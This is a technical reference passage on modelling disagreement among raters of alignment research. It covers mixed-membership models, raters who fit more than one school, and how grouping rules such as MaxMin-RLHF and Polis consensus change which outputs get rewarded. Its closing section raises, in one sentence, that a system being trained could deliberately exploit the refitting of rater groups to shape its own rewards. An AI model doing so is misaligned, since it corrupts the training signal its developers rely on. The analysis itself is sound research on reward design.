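*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses choices between two outputs when nobody records who made which choice. A panel that splits evenly produces the same data whether it consists of two camps with fixed opposite preferences, people who are all equally likely to choose either output, or people who think the outputs can't be ranked but have to pick one.

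Asking the same people again distinguishes lasting disagreement from noise. Two different raters disagree because of both, while a rater's two answers to the same question differ only because of noise. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement of a rater with themselves) = τ / 2

where τ measures lasting disagreement. If different raters disagree 50% of the time and raters contradict their own earlier choices 20% of the time, τ is 0.6, on a scale that for an evenly split panel runs from 0 to 1. Letting raters decline to choose identifies the third possibility.

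The formula assumes that raters answer afresh each time. If raters remember their first answers and repeat them, the disagreement will look more lasting than it is. If they change their minds, it will look less lasting, because the change counts as noise. A developer can distinguish noise from changes of mind by repeating some comparisons after a few weeks and others after several months. If raters contradict themselves 20% of the time at both intervals, the contradictions are probably noise. If the figure rises to 35% after several months, some raters have probably changed their minds.

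Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with 512 single choices and up to 64 repeated pairs for each comparison. A panel of ten would have to combine repeats from many papers. Lasting disagreement doesn't prove there are schools, since each rater may have lasting tastes of their own.

### Steadier groups and what they cost

The most useful remedy is for the developer to assign the same set of papers to every rater. Raters then can't choose which of those papers to score, and every pair of raters has scores to compare. A shared set also needs fewer scores for the same overlap. If ten raters all score the same ten papers, they produce 100 scores, and each pair has ten papers in common. If only four of them score each paper, as in Baig and colleagues' study, the same average overlap takes 75 papers and 300 scores.

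Baig and colleagues allowed six minutes per proposal. At that rate, the common set would take ten hours of expert time and the alternative would take thirty. But with only ten papers, the groups may depend heavily on which ones the developer picked, and the standard error for each pair is still around 0.145. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 shared papers, or 84 hours at the same rate. If the experts read full papers at an hour each, it would take 840 hours.

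Another remedy, which needs no further ratings, is to refit the model to many altered versions of the data and record how often each pair of raters ends up in the same class (their co-membership). Because this method counts pairs, it doesn't matter how each fit labels its classes. The usual way to alter the data is the bootstrap, which draws the same number of raters but allows repeats. On a panel of ten, an average draw contains only six or seven different people, and the copies of one person agree perfectly, so they can form a class of their own. It is safer to leave out three raters at a time, which can be done in 120 ways, or to keep all the raters and draw the papers at random.

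Co-membership rates need a chance baseline. If a program split ten raters at random into two groups of five, any given pair would be together in 44% of runs, so a rate of 55% is very weak evidence that two raters belong together. The rates also tend to be inflated when each run uses a subset of the raters, because any two subsets of seven drawn from the same ten share at least four people.

The analyst can also average over solutions instead of relying on one number of classes. For each solution, the probability that raters i and j belong to the same class is

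Σ_k γ_ik γ_jk

where γ_ik is rater i's membership probability for class k. Suppose this is 0.9 for one pair in the two-class solution and 0.3 in the three-class solution, and the analyst gives the solutions weights of 0.6 and 0.4 because of how well they predicted held-out ratings. The average is 0.66. This is a less tidy answer than a list of members, but it shows the developer that the pairing depends on a choice the data didn't settle.

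Changes of mind take more time to measure. Having ten raters each score ten papers again after a few weeks and once more after six months adds 200 scores, or twenty hours at six minutes each. To learn whether the groups exist outside the original panel, the developer needs a second panel of new raters. If ten of them score the same common papers, this takes as much expert time as the first panel did. Because the panels share no members, the developer would have to compare the groups by checking whether the new ones approve and reject the same papers as the old ones.

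## Raters who fit more than one school

More raters and papers make the groups more stable, but some raters, called straddlers, still won't fit any single school. A fitted model tends to place them between two schools, where very different raters can look the same.

### Four raters in the middle

Suppose experimentalists give experimental papers a 9 and theoretical papers a 3, and theorists do the reverse. Four invented raters score eight papers, four on interpretability and four on oversight, with two experimental and two theoretical papers on each topic.

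| Rater | Interpretability, experimental | Interpretability, theoretical | Oversight, experimental | Oversight, theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Tomas | 9, 9 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 9, 9 |
| Uma | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 9, 3 | 9, 3 |
| Will | 4, 8 | 8, 3 | 7, 5 | 5, 8 |

Sofia combines both schools' criteria, so she gives a middling score to a paper that satisfies only one school. Tomas sides with the experimentalists on interpretability, where experiments are easy to run, and with the theorists on oversight, because nobody can yet experiment on the systems he worries about. Uma has firm views that fit neither school, and scores papers by whether they would help the developers of today's products. Will skims the abstract and chooses a score arbitrarily.

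All four raters average 6 for both experimental and theoretical papers. Under a two-class model with the same random error in both classes, each rater's scores are equally probable in either class. If 75% of the panel are experimentalists, the model therefore gives each of the four a 0.75 probability of being one.

The developer could help tell them apart by including some papers that both schools admire and some that both reject, and by asking raters to score a few papers again some weeks later.

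| Rater | Papers that divide the schools | Papers on which the schools agree | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia, a blend | Middling scores for both kinds | Agrees with both schools | Similar scores |
| Tomas, switches by topic | High and low scores, reversed between topics | Agrees with both schools | Similar scores |
| Uma, fits neither | High and low scores, unrelated to kind or topic | Sometimes opposes both schools | Similar scores |
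| Will, careless | Scattered scores | Scattered scores | Different scores |

An undecided rater who gives everything a 6 would match Sofia on the divisive papers and on the second reading. Only papers the schools agree on would tell them apart, because Sofia would give a 9 to a paper that met both sets of criteria.

Tomas's pattern is visible only because he scored both kinds of paper on both topics. If he had scored only experimental interpretability papers and theoretical oversight papers, he would have given every paper a 9 and looked lenient. The scale also matters, because if raters could only approve or reject, Sofia would have to do one or the other with papers she finds middling, and her ratings from a single reading might look like Will's.

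Uma may be a straddler only because the model has too few schools. *Partial membership models for soft clustering of multivariate football player performance data* (2024) notes that uncertainty about someone's cluster can indicate that the model fits badly. If several raters shared her criterion, a third school could represent them. Analysts don't always choose the number of schools from the data. *Generalized Grade-of-Membership Estimation for High-dimensional Locally Dependent Data* (2024) uses three profiles for a survey of American voters because that is the convention for such data.

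### What a membership probability measures

The same problem arises with approvals and rejections. The earlier worked example began by assuming that 75% of raters belong to a class that approves experimental papers with probability 0.9 and theoretical ones with probability 0.2, and that the other 25% have the opposite rates. Rater 6 approved one of two papers of each kind and got a 0.75 probability of belonging to the larger class, equal to that class's share of raters. If the rater approved equally many papers of each kind, the probability at those rates would still be 0.75 after forty papers.

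A 0.75 probability of belonging to the experimentalist class doesn't mean that the rater is three-quarters experimentalist. A rater who had given no ratings would also get 0.75. On a panel with two equal classes, the same rater, with the same opinions and ratings, would get 0.5.

If the rater had also approved the other experimental paper, the probability would be about 0.991. One changed verdict makes the model almost certain, but it could hardly turn someone who belonged to both schools into a full member of one. (Approving an extra experimental paper, while still rejecting the earlier one, would raise the probability only to 0.93.)

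The membership probability measures how clearly the ratings show which class a rater belongs to, assuming that everyone belongs entirely to one. *On the use of bootstrap with variational inference* (2017) points out that this probability should concentrate on a single group as we collect more data about a person, even if their true position lies between groups. For example, the rater in the middle of the earlier spectrum approved six out of ten theoretical papers and had a 93% probability of belonging to the class that favours theory.

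In genetics, a person can belong to two groups without any uncertainty. Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard (2007), in *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data*, mention people who inherited genes from several populations. Even with a complete record of their DNA, we couldn't assign them to just one.

### Models with shares in several schools

Mixed-membership models estimate a degree of belonging directly. The oldest of them, the grade-of-membership model, dates from 1978 and originated in medicine. It gives rater i a share g_ik in each school k, and the shares add up to 1. The probability that the rater approves paper j is

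P(Y_ij = 1 | g_i) = Σ_k g_ik β_jk

where β_jk is the approval rate of someone who belongs entirely to school k. With the rates above, a rater with a share of 0.75 in the experimentalist school approves experimental papers with probability 0.725 and theoretical ones with probability 0.375. Given the rater's shares, the probability of a whole row of ratings is

P(row i | g_i) = Π_j Σ_k g_ik β_jk^(Y_ij) · (1 − β_jk)^(1 − Y_ij)

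The latent-class likelihood multiplies over the papers within each school, then averages over schools once per rater. The likelihood here averages over schools separately for each paper, so a rater can follow one school on one paper and another on the next.

The model also estimates how the shares vary across the panel, so it can show when few raters fit more than one school. Erosheva and colleagues measure this variation with a spread parameter, which is near zero when most people belong almost entirely to one group. In their data on older Americans' disabilities, it was about 0.1, and one profile dominated for most people. On a panel with two equally common schools, the same value would mean that only about 13% of raters had more than a 5% share in both.

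*Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) describes a way to summarise one person's shares as an effective number of groups:

exp(−Σ_k g_ik ln g_ik)

This is 1 for a rater who belongs entirely to one school, 2 for a rater split evenly between two, and about 1.4 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If an analyst used membership probabilities from a latent-class model instead of shares, the formula would measure uncertainty about which school the rater belongs to.

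Even a good estimate of how much a rater belongs to each of two schools doesn't show how the rater combines them. Erosheva and colleagues prove that a mixed-membership model with K schools and J papers makes the same predictions as a restricted latent-class model with K^J classes. With two schools and ten papers, there are 1,024 classes, one for each way of choosing which school's approval rate applies to each paper. So approvals and rejections can't distinguish a rater who weighs both schools' criteria on every paper from one who picks a school at random for each paper.

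Children doing addition also choose between methods. *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (Galyardt, 2012) cites research in which 99% of students used more than one strategy, such as remembering the answer or counting up from one of the numbers. Because the strategies differ in speed, the time a child takes can help identify which one they used when the answer alone can't. Alignment raters' written reasons could likewise help identify how they reached a rating.

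Graded scores also help. *A Tale of Two (Types of) Memberships* (Gruhl and Erosheva, 2014) compares two ways of combining groups. A mixed-membership model takes a weighted arithmetic average of their distributions. If a rater is split evenly between a school that would give a paper a 9 and one that would give it a 3, this model predicts scores near 9 half the time and near 3 the other half. A partial-membership model takes a weighted geometric average, which here gives a single bell curve centred on 6, provided both schools' scores have the same spread. Sofia fits the partial-membership model, and Tomas is closer to the mixed-membership one.

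Gruhl and Erosheva prefer the partial membership model to the mixed membership model for basketball players, some of whom combine the styles of two positions. If raters could only approve or reject, the two models would be hard to tell apart. For a rater split evenly between a school that approves at a rate of 0.9 and one that approves at 0.2, mixed membership predicts a rate of 0.55 and partial membership predicts 0.60. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of ratings.

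The basic mixed-membership model also leaves out what distinguishes Tomas, which is that his choice of school depends on the topic. *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data* (2021) assigns a person to profiles by groups of questions instead of question by question. A developer could group papers by topic in the same way, or fit a separate model to each topic and compare the shares. *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (2015) took the second approach with survey respondents' rankings of public policies, and one subgroup's share was much higher for AIDS policy than for drug or alcohol policy.

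### How much data the shares need

Estimating a share takes many more ratings than guessing a class. For a rater split evenly between the two schools in the example, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.36 after four papers, 0.16 after twenty and 0.1 after fifty. These figures hold only if the analyst already knows each school's approval rates and every paper divides the schools sharply. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study scored 54 proposals each on average, but all were for empirical projects, so many of them might not have separated experimentalists from theorists.

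Having many people answer doesn't make up for asking too few questions. Erosheva and colleagues simulated 5,000 people answering 16 questions, and their model recovered two of the three profiles very well. With seven profiles and ten questions, the estimates were noticeably worse, and the researchers suspected they had too few questions and too few people.

The model also needs some raters who belong entirely to one school, because otherwise the ratings don't determine the schools' approval rates. In the earlier example of a spectrum, raters at five evenly spaced positions approved theoretical papers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the two schools' approval rates are 0.1 and 0.9, the raters' shares in the theory-minded school are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so the most extreme raters each belong entirely to one school. If the rates are 0 and 1, the shares are 10%, 30%,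 50%, 70% and 90%, so every rater belongs partly to both schools. Both descriptions fit the ratings equally well.

*Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026), which covers continuous data such as graded scores, first looks for pure individuals, who belong to only one group, and then estimates everyone else's shares. Its accuracy guarantee also requires the groups to be well separated. The estimated shares are also difficult to check on real data. *Finding mixed memberships in categorical data* (2023) says that earlier work on the grade-of-membership model had no measure of their quality in that setting, and proposes one.

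With only two schools, a mixed-membership model only places raters on a spectrum. A rater's share in one school determines the share in the other, so one number describes each rater, as on any latent dimension. Naming the two ends is useful only if they correspond to real schools. Erosheva and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether a single scale could explain the disability data. They rejected the single scale and then considered only models with three or more profiles.

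With three schools, the model can represent more kinds of raters, because a rater can combine any two schools without the third. But if no rater combines the first and third schools without the second, the second may just be the middle of a spectrum. A developer could test this by checking whether raters' shares in the three schools predict withheld ratings better than their positions on a single scale do.

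### Better judges or less committed ones

One argument for valuing straddlers is that neither school's preferences distort their scores much. Suppose there are two equally large schools, whose preferences move their members' scores for a paper up or down by three points, and individual errors have a standard deviation of two points. A partisan's score will typically be 3.6 points away from the quality that everyone recognises, while Sofia's will typically be two points away. Sofia might also notice errors that the members of one school all overlook, because she checks each paper against both schools' criteria.

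A balanced panel removes much of this advantage. The average of one score from each school is off by only 1.4 points, the same as the average of two scores from raters like Sofia. Straddlers are therefore most useful when one school dominates the panel or very few people read each paper. Even then, a rater halfway between two schools may be wrong, since one of the schools may be right about the paper.

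The opposite argument is that people in the middle know or care less. If so, their scores should be less consistent. There is some reason to distrust weakly held judgements. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only on judgements they held with strong confidence after discussion.

A study of a monastery suggests that both arguments can be right about different people. Sampson, a sociologist, observed 18 novices and described several factions and three "waverers" who took no side. Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels*, inferred the novices' shares in three groups from their reports about one another. Two of the waverers, Ramuald and Victor, had uncertain affiliations. John Bosco and Gregory, who led one of the factions, also had ties to all three groups, but they were so committed that the monastery expelled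 them over religious differences.

The third waverer, Amand, did not look mixed in the combined data. His divided position appeared only when Airoldi and colleagues analysed relations such as influence and praise separately. Their data covered relationships rather than ratings, but an overall score could hide a rater's divided position in the same way. A rater might agree with experimentalists about rigour and with theorists about importance, and separate scores for rigour and importance would show this.

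Most economists in the middle of the political spectrum do seem to have opinions. In the 2011 survey, Van Gunten found that this group, whose beliefs were only loosely related, chose "agree with provisos" for 30% of statements, compared with 26% for economists with closely related beliefs. That difference is too small to explain why the middle group's beliefs were so much less closely related.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison for alignment raters. A developer could ask for confidence ratings and compare straddlers' second readings with those of committed members of each school. If the straddlers were just as confident and consistent, it would be hard to call them uncommitted. To find out whether they were better judges, the developer would need ratings of papers collected before later research confirmed or refuted the papers' claims.

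### Where to put straddlers

The simplest option is forced assignment, which puts every rater in the most probable class. This is reasonable when a rater probably belongs to one school and a few more papers would show which. But it would make Sofia, Tomas, Uma and Will all experimentalists, although none of them leans that way. Forced assignment tends to put raters with evenly balanced scores in the larger school, so the panel looks more one-sided than it is.

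Fractional weights avoid this by counting a rater partly in each school. Sofia could count as half an experimentalist and half a theorist. The weights must come from estimated shares, because her membership probability of 0.75 would count her mostly as an experimentalist. Tomas should count fully in one school for interpretability and fully in the other for oversight. Fractional weights don't work for Uma or Will, because they would mix Uma's criterion into the averages of two schools that don't share it and spread Will's errors across both.

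It would be better to put Uma in a separate group, especially if other raters share her criterion. A single group for all the leftover raters would be a poor substitute, because an average of her scores and Tomas's would represent nobody's view of good research. But if every group had equal weight, a group of one would have as much influence as an entire school.

It is appropriate for the developer to exclude Will because his scores are inconsistent, but not because he is in the middle. Removing everyone in the middle would also remove Sofia and make the remaining panel look more divided than the original one.

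Models can also set aside unusual responses without discarding the person. Erosheva and colleagues added a separate compartment for people who reported no disabilities, which held about 15% of the sample. The preferred number of profiles then fell from nine to eight, because the original model had used two nearly identical profiles for healthy people. A similar compartment could keep raters who approve everything from distorting the schools. The policy survey's model had a "non-informative" subgroup. It could assign a respondent's ranking on one topic to that subgroup and still use the person's other answers. With such a subgroup, a rater who was careless about oversight papers could still contribute to the ratings of interpretability papers.

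The best option depends on which kind of multi-school rater the developer has, and finding out takes little time compared with collecting the original ratings. At Baig and colleagues' rate of six minutes per proposal, it would take just over three hours of total rater time for all four raters to score the eight papers again.

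## How the grouping changes which research is rewarded

After sorting raters into groups, including those who fit more than one, a developer has to combine their scores for each output into one reward. A plain average ignores the groups. Equal weighting averages the group means regardless of group size, and the worst-off-group rule uses the lowest group mean. Because the last two rules depend on who is in each group, regrouping the raters can change which research the system learns to produce, even if no rater changes a score.

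### One set of scores, three winners

In the invented panel of eight introduced earlier, six experimentalists each gave outputs A, B and C scores of 9, 2 and 6, while two theorists each gave them 2, 9 and 6. The plain averages are 7.25 for A, 3.75 for B and 6 for C, so A wins.

Grouping raters by employer doesn't change the result. Both employers' means are the same as the whole panel's, so A wins under either rule, and the two groups appear to agree.

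Grouping raters by their scores separates the schools, and C then wins under both rules. With equal weight, A and B score 5.5 each and C scores 6. Under the worst-off-group rule, A and B score 2 each and C scores 6. The table adds other ways of dividing the same people.

| Groups | Equal weight (A, B, C) | Winner | Worst-off group (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 7.25, 3.75, 6 | A | 7.25, 3.75, 6 | A |
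| Two employers | 7.25, 3.75, 6 | A | 7.25, 3.75, 6 | A |
| Six experimentalists; two theorists | 5.5, 5.5, 6 | C | 2, 2, 6 | C |
| Three experimentalists; three experimentalists; two theorists | 6.67, 4.33, 6 | A | 2, 2, 6 | C |
| Six experimentalists; each theorist alone | 4.33, 6.67, 6 | B | 2, 2, 6 | C |
| Every rater alone | 7.25, 3.75, 6 | A | 2, 2, 6 | C |

When every group has equal weight, any of the three outputs can win, depending on how the raters are grouped. Splitting the experimentalists into two groups raises their share of the total weight from half to two thirds, and A wins. Likewise, B wins if the theorists are split instead. These splits don't change the result under the worst-off-group rule, because the new groups have the same means as the old ones.

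The size of the rewards matters as well as their order, because training responds to each output's advantage over the average reward. If the system currently produces the three outputs equally often, their advantages are:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +1.58 | −1.92 | +0.33 |
| Equal weight, two schools | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Worst-off group, two schools | −1.33 | −1.33 | +2.67 |

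The plain average pushes the system strongly towards A. Equal weighting pushes it weakly towards C, and the worst-off-group rule pushes it towards C eight times as strongly as equal weighting does.

It isn't clear that C should win. Nobody dislikes or admires it, and if one school is right about A or B, both group rules teach the system to avoid the best research available. The statistical model for graded scores can't resolve this, because two different descriptions of A fit the scores perfectly. One gives A a quality of 7.25, with school effects of +1.75 for experimentalists and −5.25 for theorists. The other gives it a quality of 5.5, with effects of +3.5 and −3.5. The first defines quality as the panel's average and the second as the average of the schools' averages, so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

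### A ninth rater

Now a ninth rater joins and scores the outputs 7, 7 and 3. These scores differ from the experimentalists' by 2, 5 and 3 points and from the theorists' by 5, 2 and 3, so they fit both schools equally well. If the two schools have equal weight, the rewards depend on which school the developer assigns this rater to.

| Where the ninth rater goes | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
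| With the theorists | 6.33 | 5.17 | 5.50 | A |
| With the experimentalists | 5.36 | 5.86 | 5.79 | B |
| Half in each school | 5.92 | 5.49 | 5.58 | A |
| Three quarters experimentalist, one quarter theorist | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | None |
| Alone, as a third group | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | A and B tie |

The new rater likes A and B equally, but the school they are placed in decides which one wins, because they moderate that school's ratings. Joining as one of three theorists raises the theorists' mean for A from 2 to 3.67, while joining as one of seven experimentalists raises the experimentalists' mean for B from 2 to 2.71.

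Forced assignment would probably put the rater in the larger class, with the experimentalists, and B would win. The fourth row uses the rater's membership probability as a fractional weight, which produces an exact three-way tie.

Under the worst-off-group rule, C wins however the ninth rater is grouped. But this rule can give a single person a veto. If the ninth rater had scored C at 1 instead of 3 and formed a separate group, C's reward would be 1, and A and B would tie at 2.

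### What splitting can do to the lowest mean

Splitting a group can raise or lower an output's reward under equal weight. Under the worst-off-group rule, it can never raise it. To see why, take a group of n raters whose mean score for some output is m, and split it into groups of n₁ and n₂ raters with means m₁ and m₂. Then

m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / n

so m is a weighted average of m₁ and m₂ and can't be smaller than both. The lower of the two new means is therefore at most m. The other groups' means stay the same, so the lowest mean on the panel either falls or doesn't change. The same argument applies to every further split, until each rater is alone and the reward is the lowest single score. In reverse, merging groups can never lower an output's reward.

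The winner can still change, because splitting a group may lower some outputs' scores more than others. Dividing the panel of eight into its two schools lowers A from 7.25 to 2 but leaves C at 6. Someone who wanted A to win under this rule would therefore merge A's critics into a larger group of admirers, as grouping by employer happens to do.

Small groups also make the rule noisier. If six experimentalists and two theorists would all give an output a 6 without random error, but each score has an error with a standard deviation of two points, the lower of the two group means will average about 5.35. An output that clearly divides the schools loses almost nothing this way, because the same group has the lower mean every time. Random error therefore mainly lowers the results of outputs that the schools agree on, which are the ones the rule is meant to favour.

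### What a pooled reward cannot recover

When raters choose between outputs instead of scoring them, a single reward model learns from everyone's pooled choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that these choices don't determine the average reward, even with unlimited data.

Their proof compares two populations choosing between outputs a and b. In the first, everyone prefers b by 0.69 points of reward and so chooses a one time in three. In the second, half the people prefer b by 6.9 points and almost never choose a, while the other half prefer a by 0.69 points and choose it about two times in three. Overall, the second population also chooses a about one time in three.

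The pooled data are identical, but b's average advantage is 0.69 points in the first population and about 3.1 in the second. This gap grows without limit as the strong preference gets stronger, so no method can give approximately the right answer for both. The proof applies to methods that have no information about who made each choice. A developer who knows, or can infer, which half each person belongs to could estimate the halves separately. Measuring a margin of 6.9 points would still take thousands of choices, because people with that preference choose a only about once in a thousand times. Graded scores show the strength of a preference more directly, if raters use the scale the same way.

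Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a related result about minorities. They show that a single reward model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. In their linear model, the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that suit group u is at least

ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

where η_u is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an output. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so this minimum distance is three times as large for a group that supplies a quarter of the data as for one that supplies the rest.

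### How MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is a version of the worst-off-group rule that uses inferred groups. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training this reference describes.) The developer sets the number of groups, and the method then alternates between two steps. First, it assigns each person h to the group whose reward model best explains that person's choices:

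group of h = the u that maximises Π_t σ(r_u(x_t, a_t) − r_u(x_t, b_t))

Here t indexes the person's choices, and a_t is the output they preferred to b_t. The method then retrains each group's reward model on the choices of the people assigned to that group. This is expectation-maximization with hard assignment, and it ignores the groups' shares, so only chance would decide which group the ninth rater above is put in.

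The method then trains the system, whose behaviour is π, towards

max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over tasks and over the outputs the system produces. The last term is a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model π_ref. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the system to please that group.

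The MaxMin-RLHF objective takes the minimum across schools after averaging over outputs, whereas the worst-off-group rule takes it for each output separately. If both schools gave C a 5 instead of a 6, the worst-off-group rule would still reward C most, giving it 5 and giving A and B 2 each. But a system that produced A half the time and B the other half would get an average of 5.5 from each school, so MaxMin-RLHF would score that mixture above C. It would train the system to alternate between research that one school admires and research that the other admires, instead of producing compromises.

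Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. Adding five points to every reward in one group's model wouldn't change how well the model fits that group's choices, but it could stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. The developer therefore needs something other than the choices, such as a way of scaling the reward models, to make rewards comparable across groups. The problem is milder with graded scores, but a group of strict raters will often look worst off unless the developer first corrects for their strictness.

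### The experiments behind it

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model already old in 2024, to write film reviews. The simulated preferences came from a majority that wanted positive reviews (80% of the data) and a minority that wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced reviews that were very positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

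For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators with different preferences. They created 40 annotators per group and used 30 of them for training. They first measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group came to dominate the data.

| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
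|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The model already did no better than chance for the minority when the majority was twice as large. The panel of eight is more uneven, with three times as many experimentalists as theorists.

For all three pairs of groups tested, the clustering step assigned everyone to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained models' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell below gives two win rates, first by the first group's preferences and then by the second's. The second group was the minority in the unbalanced data.

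| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1 : 1 | Single reward, 10 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Compared with the ten-to-one models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and never lowered the majority's. But its training data seem to have contained equal numbers from both groups, so the one-to-one column is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the group that had been the minority gained 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than any single one.

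The test was also easy for the clustering step, because the researchers had built exactly two groups with distinct tastes and told the method to look for two. They didn't try three groups or add annotators who fitted neither of the two, so the experiment doesn't show what the system would have learned from a wrong grouping.

### When the worst-off group is small

Giving a group its own reward model helps only if the group supplies enough data to train one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) criticise MaxMin-RLHF on this point in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that a minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. In theory, the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group, so the error bound for a group that supplies 1% of the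 choices is roughly ten times as wide as the bound for a model trained on all of them.

In their solution, every group's reward model uses the same traits, estimated from all the data, and only the weights on these traits differ between groups. A school with two raters would then need to supply only enough data to estimate its own weights.

In the first test, with GPT-2, the majority preferred short film reviews, and the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the second, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, solved school problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted them short and the minority mainly wanted detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. For comparison, training with the true preferences reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

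| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped at every minority size on the reviews task. On the mathematics task, it helped only at minority sizes up to 10%, and MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%. SharedRep-RLHF's mathematics score was also lowest when the minority was largest, which is odd because the method should improve with more minority data. The designers gave the groups a common preference in both tasks, so the results show that the method can exploit such a preference but don't show that real groups have one. Schools of alignment research probably do have a common preference,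 since most raters would object to a broken experiment or a false proof.

On a panel of alignment raters, even 20% may be only one or two people. If two of ten raters were theorists and four randomly chosen raters scored each proposal, the same number as in Baig and colleagues' study, a third of the proposals would have no score from a theorist. For those proposals, the developer would have to use a reward model trained on two people's scores to predict the theorists' mean, and that prediction would set the reward whenever it was the lowest group mean.

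Mukherjee and colleagues assume the developer already knows who belongs to which group, and note that an inferred clustering could replace this knowledge. They varied the size of the groups, but not who was in them.

### Group-informed consensus in Polis

Polis, an online public consultation tool, has used a rule based on inferred groups for years, though with citizens instead of expert raters. Participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports that national or local governments in Taiwan, Finland, Germany and several other countries have used Polis. Anthropic also used it with about a thousand American adults to draft a document meant to guide language models.

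Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, then uses k-means to divide them into opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how Polis tries two to five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. In a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation, this produced five groups.

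The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then identifies statements with broad support. For each statement, it calculates

consensus = Π_k (agreements in group k + 1) / (votes in group k + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate for a group with no votes to one half. Because the formula multiplies the groups' estimates together, one small group that opposes a statement can keep that statement's score low even if everyone else supports it.

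The rule lies between equal weight and the worst-off-group rule, and also depends on the grouping. Suppose 40 experimentalists and ten theorists each approve or reject two papers. All the experimentalists approve paper P, but only two of the theorists do. Paper Q has 70% approval in both groups.

| Groups | Paper P | Paper Q |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two schools | 0.24 | 0.46 |
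| Experimentalists in four groups of ten; theorists | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Q wins when the schools are separated, which is the result the rule is meant to produce. Splitting the experimentalists into four groups puts P ahead again, because each extra group lowers Q's score by about 30% and P's by very little. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

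Polis's groups depend on technical choices. Gelauff studied 119 conversations, nearly all with at least 100 participants. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, whereas Gelauff clustered the final votes afresh. In the 112 conversations where he could compare the number of groups, he got the same number in only 70, more in 33 and fewer in nine. He concludes that the votes alone don't reproduce the published result, but doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. The software also caps the number of groups based on the size of the conversation, and the cap for a panel of ten is two. A developer who used it on such a panel would get exactly two groups, whatever the raters thought.

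### Letting the trained system shift its judges

One objection to inferred groups is that the system being trained may influence them. Ye and Benton collect new feedback on the system's latest outputs during training. If a developer does this and also refits the groups to the new feedback, the system's outputs help determine which raters are grouped together, and so which outputs get the highest rewards.

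This could happen with the panel of eight. Under the worst-off-group rule, the system learns to produce papers like C, which everyone scores at about 6. Scores for these papers don't differ between the two schools, so a model refitted to them can divide the raters only by random error, and the grouping that rewarded such papers is lost. If the refitted model finds two groups of four, there are 35 possible divisions. In 20 of them, the two theorists are in different groups, and a new paper like A would earn 7.25 and beat C. In the other 15 they are together, the lowest group mean for A is 5.5, and C still wins. Under equal weight, A would win after any of these divisions, because averaging two groups of equal size gives the plain average.

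Ordinary training would produce this even if the system didn't intend it, although a system that understood the procedure might be able to exploit it deliberately.

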